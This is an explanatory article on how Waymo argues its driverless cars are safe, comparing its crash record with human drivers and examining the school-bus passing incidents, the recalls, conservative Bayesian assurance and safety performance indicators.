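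## Waymo's safety case and its crash record

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so the company can measure safety directly by counting crashes. Its cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, but this failure has had almost no effect on the crash count.

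### How Waymo argues that its cars are safe

Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The main claim is that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and engineers support this claim by addressing three layers of hazards. Architectural hazards come from faults in equipment or software, such as a failed sensor. Behavioural hazards arise when everything works as built but the car drives badly, for example by misjudging a gap in traffic. Operational hazards come from running the service, including maintaining the cars and advising them remotely.

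Design analysis and hardware tests are the most important evidence for the first layer. For behaviour, Waymo relies heavily on simulation, where it can replay reconstructed crashes and compare its software with a model of an attentive human driver. It uses road data to predict how a new release will perform, and later to check the prediction. A further step, which the unofficial summary *Waymo Safety Methodology* lists as Case Credibility Assessment, is to check whether the argument is sound and the evidence is good enough.

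Waymo has published this method but not the completed safety case, so outsiders can't compare its argument with its test results as they can for SMIRK. They can, however, download and examine its crash data. Waymo (2025) also keeps earlier versions available because it revises both its data and its methods.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

The latest figures, reported by EVwire, cover more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. They include the percentage reduction in each type of crash and the number of crashes avoided, and the table's other columns are calculated from these. The 95% ranges account for chance in Waymo's own crashes but not for uncertainty in the human crash rate.

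| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The comparison includes crashes that were another driver's fault. Waymo had reported reductions of 92%, 83% and 82% at 170 million miles, so the result has been stable as the fleet has grown.

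The human benchmark is harder to establish than Waymo's own crash count. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets (roads other than freeways) in the areas where it operates. An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), built its benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state figures for miles driven, and compared 11 crash types separately.

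ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, who thinks that Waymo has driven far enough for accurate comparisons and that consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. ArenaEV objects that the average human driver's car may be old and lack modern safety technology. A comparison with new cars that have automatic braking would be fairer and would probably show a smaller benefit. Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, when a crash can't injure anyone inside them.

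These objections cast more doubt on the size of the benefit than on whether it exists. The reduction in injuries would disappear only if the human benchmark were more than five times too high. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag is therefore strong. The evidence on serious injuries is fairly strong, even though it rests on about three crashes.

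### Why deaths are still unsettled

Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had two or three in 220 million miles, although the national rate covers many roads unlike those Waymo uses. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in ten chance of covering that distance without a fatal accident.

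RAND's estimate that a fleet must drive 275 million miles to show that it matches the human death rate assumes no deaths. Waymo should have passed that distance in about July 2026, but one of its cars had already been in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo did nothing wrong, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include the crash. One fatal crash raises the requirement to about 430 million miles, which the fleet would reach in 2027 at its reported pace.

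Matching human drivers is also a modest target. Bloomfield and Rushby consider one death per billion miles a reasonable goal on technical grounds. Demonstrating that rate would take three billion miles without a death, or more than 14 years at four million miles a week. They think the public may demand a rate 100 or even 1,000 times better than that of human drivers, and quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that a tenfold improvement would be "nowhere near good enough". No single version of the software will be in use long enough for road mileage to support a claim that strong.

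### Passing stopped school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and stay stopped while children get on or off. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation the following month. NHTSA (2025) noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and thought it likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

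Waymo explained the problem in its December recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software included a feature to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

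The feature had been present earlier without causing this behaviour, so the fault came from its interaction with the new predictor. Similarly, the simulated car's guard became less effective when the car's driving model changed.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

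In a letter to Waymo, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that the company's cars illegally passed its school buses between the start of the school year and 20 November (Austin ISD, 2025). School Bus Fleet reports that five of these came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, although some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. In one case, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. School Transportation News reports that the total had reached 24 by mid-January. Atlanta's schools recorded another six.

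The best-documented failure after the fix had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

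Asking a person for help was a sensible recovery action in principle, but its value depends on how often the person answers correctly. Waymo would have to measure that, as a hospital measures how staff respond to sepsis alerts. Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning, which shows that human drivers are not a demanding standard for this hazard.

In March the NTSB added another Austin incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370. The board has not yet determined a probable cause. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He also wrote that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

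On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query is not a finding of fault. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public, and that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

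### Whether a good average or a repair covers one hazard

Waymo's low crash rate provides little evidence about whether its cars are safe for children crossing in front of school buses. None of the known passes caused a collision, so none appears in the comparison with human drivers. Even if one had caused a serious injury, Waymo's count of such crashes would have risen from three to four, and its reduction relative to human drivers would have fallen only from 94% to 92%.

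The overall crash rate does matter in deciding whether to keep the fleet on the road while engineers look for a remedy. If each mile driven by Waymo replaces a mile driven by a person, stopping all of Waymo's cars would probably lead to more injuries. Austin's schools asked only that Waymo stop operating during school pickup and drop-off hours. The overall rate is a weak argument against that request, because the cars could still provide most of their benefit at other times.

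Comparing how Waymo's cars and human drivers handle stopped school buses requires the number of stopped buses each group encountered, which the published counts don't include. Austin's bus cameras recorded more than 7,000 violations by all drivers that school year, and Waymo's cars committed 24 of them, or about 0.3%. Waymo's cars would have had a lower violation rate than the average driver if they made up 1% of the traffic that met a stopped bus, but about three times the average rate if they made up 0.1%.

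The repair is weak evidence for a different reason. Waymo identified a cause, changed the software and validated the change, which supports only the claim that this cause is gone. A parent needs to know that the car will stay stopped for the bus, regardless of what might cause it to move. In the January incident, the car moved again after stopping on its own and requesting assistance.

The fix may have worked even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the fleet drove about two million miles a week in that period. If NHTSA's count runs until November 2026, it includes about 35 school weeks after the fix, during which weekly mileage roughly doubled. The fleet would then have driven perhaps seven times as much after the fix as before it. Even if the fix prevented 80% of violations per mile, there would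 still be more violations after it than before. NHTSA therefore needs violation rates by cause and software version to judge whether the fix worked.

Waymo's seven months without a citation are limited evidence of improvement, because the first case Waymo detected did not lead to a citation, so citations undercount violations by an unknown amount. If every violation led to a citation, twenty school weeks without one would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen to a tenth or less of the about 1.5 passes a week that Austin recorded in autumn 2025.

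A similar sequence occurred on freeways. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars in June 2026 because some had entered closed construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two more recalls in November, which covered all 4,488 driverless vehicles. One was for driving into closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. California had barred the cars from its freeways a few days earlier, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

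### Combining design evidence with a failure-free record

A road record and an understanding of the design can together support a stronger claim than either can alone. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend combining them with conservative Bayesian inference. This method starts with an assessor's confidence that a system has no faults, adds a period of operation without failure, and assumes the worst about everything else.

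In their example, an assessor is 95% confident that a system has no faults. If the system then runs for n hours without failing, they conclude that it is likely to run for about another 10n hours without failing. Without the prior confidence, n failure-free hours would give only even odds of another n.

A short calculation shows where the improvement comes from. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that there are no faults. If there is a fault, it causes failures at some constant but unknown rate. Let x be the chance that a system with this fault would have survived the first n hours. The probability that the system also survives the next m hours is then:

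[θ + (1 − θ)x^(1 + m/n)] / [θ + (1 − θ)x]

The assessor doesn't know x, so they use the value that makes the chance of survival lowest. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up in the first n hours, and one that causes extremely rare failures is unlikely to cause one in the next m, so the worst case lies in between. If the assessor is 95% confident that there are no faults (θ = 95%), the chance of surviving another n hours is at least 98.7%, and the chance of surviving another 10n is at least 96.4%. If the assessor is only 50% confident, these figures fall to 83% and 60%.

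Most of the assurance in the first case comes from the prior. An assessor who is 95% sure that there are no faults is already at least 95% sure, before any testing, that there will be no failures over any period. The method is therefore only as good as the grounds for that 95%. Careful analysis of a simple guard can provide them, but a developer can't assume the same figure for a learned driving system.

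### Starting with a small fleet

Bloomfield and Rushby extend the method, through what they call bootstrapping, to systems that must be safe for far longer than anyone can test them. A fleet that needs a billion hours without a catastrophic failure doesn't need them all in its first year. If the first few vehicles will run for 100,000 hours that year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to begin. The first year's operation then becomes evidence for a larger fleet in the second year. If the fleet's use grew as fast as the tenfold rule allows and nothing failed, it would pass a billion hours in the fifth year.

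Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, because the first users become test subjects for a system that nobody has good reason to trust. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence. They agree with him that early users face a greater estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethical because the risk is tolerable from the start and experience lowers the estimate further. Their reply holds only if the initial confidence was justified. If that confidence was too high, the first passengers and the pedestrians around them faced a risk that no one had shown to be tolerable, and the pedestrians had not agreed to it.

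Software updates are a further problem for the calculation, which assumes that the future will resemble the past. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a safety case must deal separately with updates, changes in the environment and new security threats. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but the company says the school-bus fault first appeared with the August release, so the cars' earlier experience with school buses came from different software.

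A developer can reasonably carry over some of its evidence after an update, but it needs a specific argument about what the update could affect. Treating every update as a new system would discard nearly all the evidence several times a year, while treating it as the same system would have meant counting 100 million miles in favour of the August release. The argument would have been difficult to make for that release, because it changed a general predictor of other road users' behaviour, and such a change can affect almost any manoeuvre.

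Bootstrapping also assumes that nothing fails. When something fails in aviation, the usual response is to investigate, repair the fault and, in extreme cases, ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. The model supports Waymo's decision to fix its cars without withdrawing them, if the company learns about failures quickly and checks whether each repair worked.

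### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, addresses that need with safety performance indicators. Each one connects a measurement to a claim in the safety case and sets a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false as it stands, and the developer has to correct the system or the safety case. An ordinary performance indicator, such as the number of trips completed, isn't tied to a claim in the safety case.

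Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a car will not hit pedestrians, supported by a lesser claim that it stays at least a metre away from them. The car can come closer than a metre many times without hitting anyone, so engineers get a warning before anyone is injured. Repeated violations by one car may mean that its sensors are dirty. If there are too many across the whole fleet, something is probably wrong with the software or the safety case.

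This makes the distance from pedestrians a leading indicator. A lagging indicator, such as the number of crashes, measures harm that has already happened. Waymo's comparison with human drivers uses only lagging indicators, which is why the school-bus failures changed its results so little.

For school buses, the claim might be that the car remains stopped until the bus withdraws its stop arm. One indicator would be the share of encounters in which the car moves too soon, and another the share of questions about school buses that remote assistants answer wrongly. Waymo evidently did some of this monitoring, since it found the first case and its engineers then analysed a rising rate of such events. But the first indicator needs to count early moves whatever their cause. If it counted only cars that moved because they calculated they were blocking the bus, it would have stayed at zero on 12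 January.

An indicator can be unreliable, as the gap between violations and citations shows. A fleet with poor reporting will have few violations on record and appear safe. Some researchers therefore propose a second set of monitors to check that the indicators are working.

### Updating confidence in a cone detector

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) use an indicator to raise or lower confidence in a claim while a system is running. Their example is a simulated car that must recognise roadworks. Its learned component, a version of YOLO, detects traffic cones. In tests before use, the component found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%.

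Herd and Heinemann express confidence in the detector's performance as three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). The test results give 0.9558, 0.0434 and 0.0008. They then increase the uncertainty because they can't be sure the test images were good enough.

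During operation, a monitor counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in an image. After every ten images, it turns the number of violations into an opinion of the same form. The update rule is:

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

Here ω is the existing opinion about the claim and ω_SPI is the opinion from the latest ten images. The operation ⊕ combines the evidence from both, which reduces uncertainty. The operation ⊠ then uses any evidence of violations (¬ω_SPI) to turn some of the belief into disbelief.

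If three of the ten images contain violations and we leave out the extra uncertainty, adding the new counts to the old ones would lower belief only slightly, from 0.9558 to 0.9547. But the monitor's disbelief is 3/12, or 0.25. If the second step moves that share of the belief into disbelief, belief falls to about 0.72. Herd and Heinemann intend this larger drop because they want a violation to have an immediate effect, and they accept that the result is no longer an ordinary Bayesian estimate.

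In one simulated scenario, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim dropped at once and recovered slowly. In a second scenario, which had no violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night-time scenario left considerable uncertainty because it supplied too few images. These runs show that the rule behaves as its designers wanted, but not that it would predict or prevent accidents.

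The threshold in the example is also too lenient for the claim. A detector that missed four of every ten cones in every image would never cause a violation, so confidence in its performance would keep rising even though its recall had fallen from 96% to 60%. The method also assumes that successive groups of images are independent, which is doubtful when a car is approaching the same row of cones.

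The simulator supplies the true position of every cone, so the monitor can identify what the detector has missed. A real car poses a more basic difficulty, because on a road someone has to find the missed objects by other means, such as a second sensor or a later review of recordings. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that their method depends on accurate data and well-chosen thresholds.

*CUBICS*, from the same German research institute, addresses the problem of averages. It divides a component's operating domain into situations, such as rain at night, and estimates reliability separately for each. To get an overall figure, it weights each estimate by how often the situation occurs. If it is unclear whether it is raining, the method divides the new evidence between the possible situations.

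Its developers apply this to a detector trained on real driving images and compare the results with a single failure rate for all conditions. The separate estimates reveal weaknesses and gaps in the data that the single rate hides. If a developer treated "stopped school bus ahead" as a separate situation, 100 million miles of other driving would add nothing to the estimate for it. This method requires more data, because three yes-or-no conditions already produce eight situations, and each needs enough examples.

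### What the rules require

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require both a safety case and reporting from the road. The United States would have to write its own rule for these requirements to apply there.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal rules on automated driving focus on reporting. A standing order from 2021 requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. When a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA (2026) then opened an investigation.

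The order covers only crashes, so it does not apply when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Video of the Atlanta incident led to the first investigation, and the Austin schools had their own cameras. A manufacturer that recalls a product must describe the defect and its remedy. Waymo's recall notice gives the cause and the dates of the fix in detail, but does not give the rate of violations per school bus encounter before or after the fix.

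Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats safety and traffic offences separately. The government must set safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must also be able to travel "legally", which the Act defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A crash rate can support only the claim that a vehicle is safe enough. To show that it travels legally, a manufacturer would need to count infractions, including those that harmed nobody.
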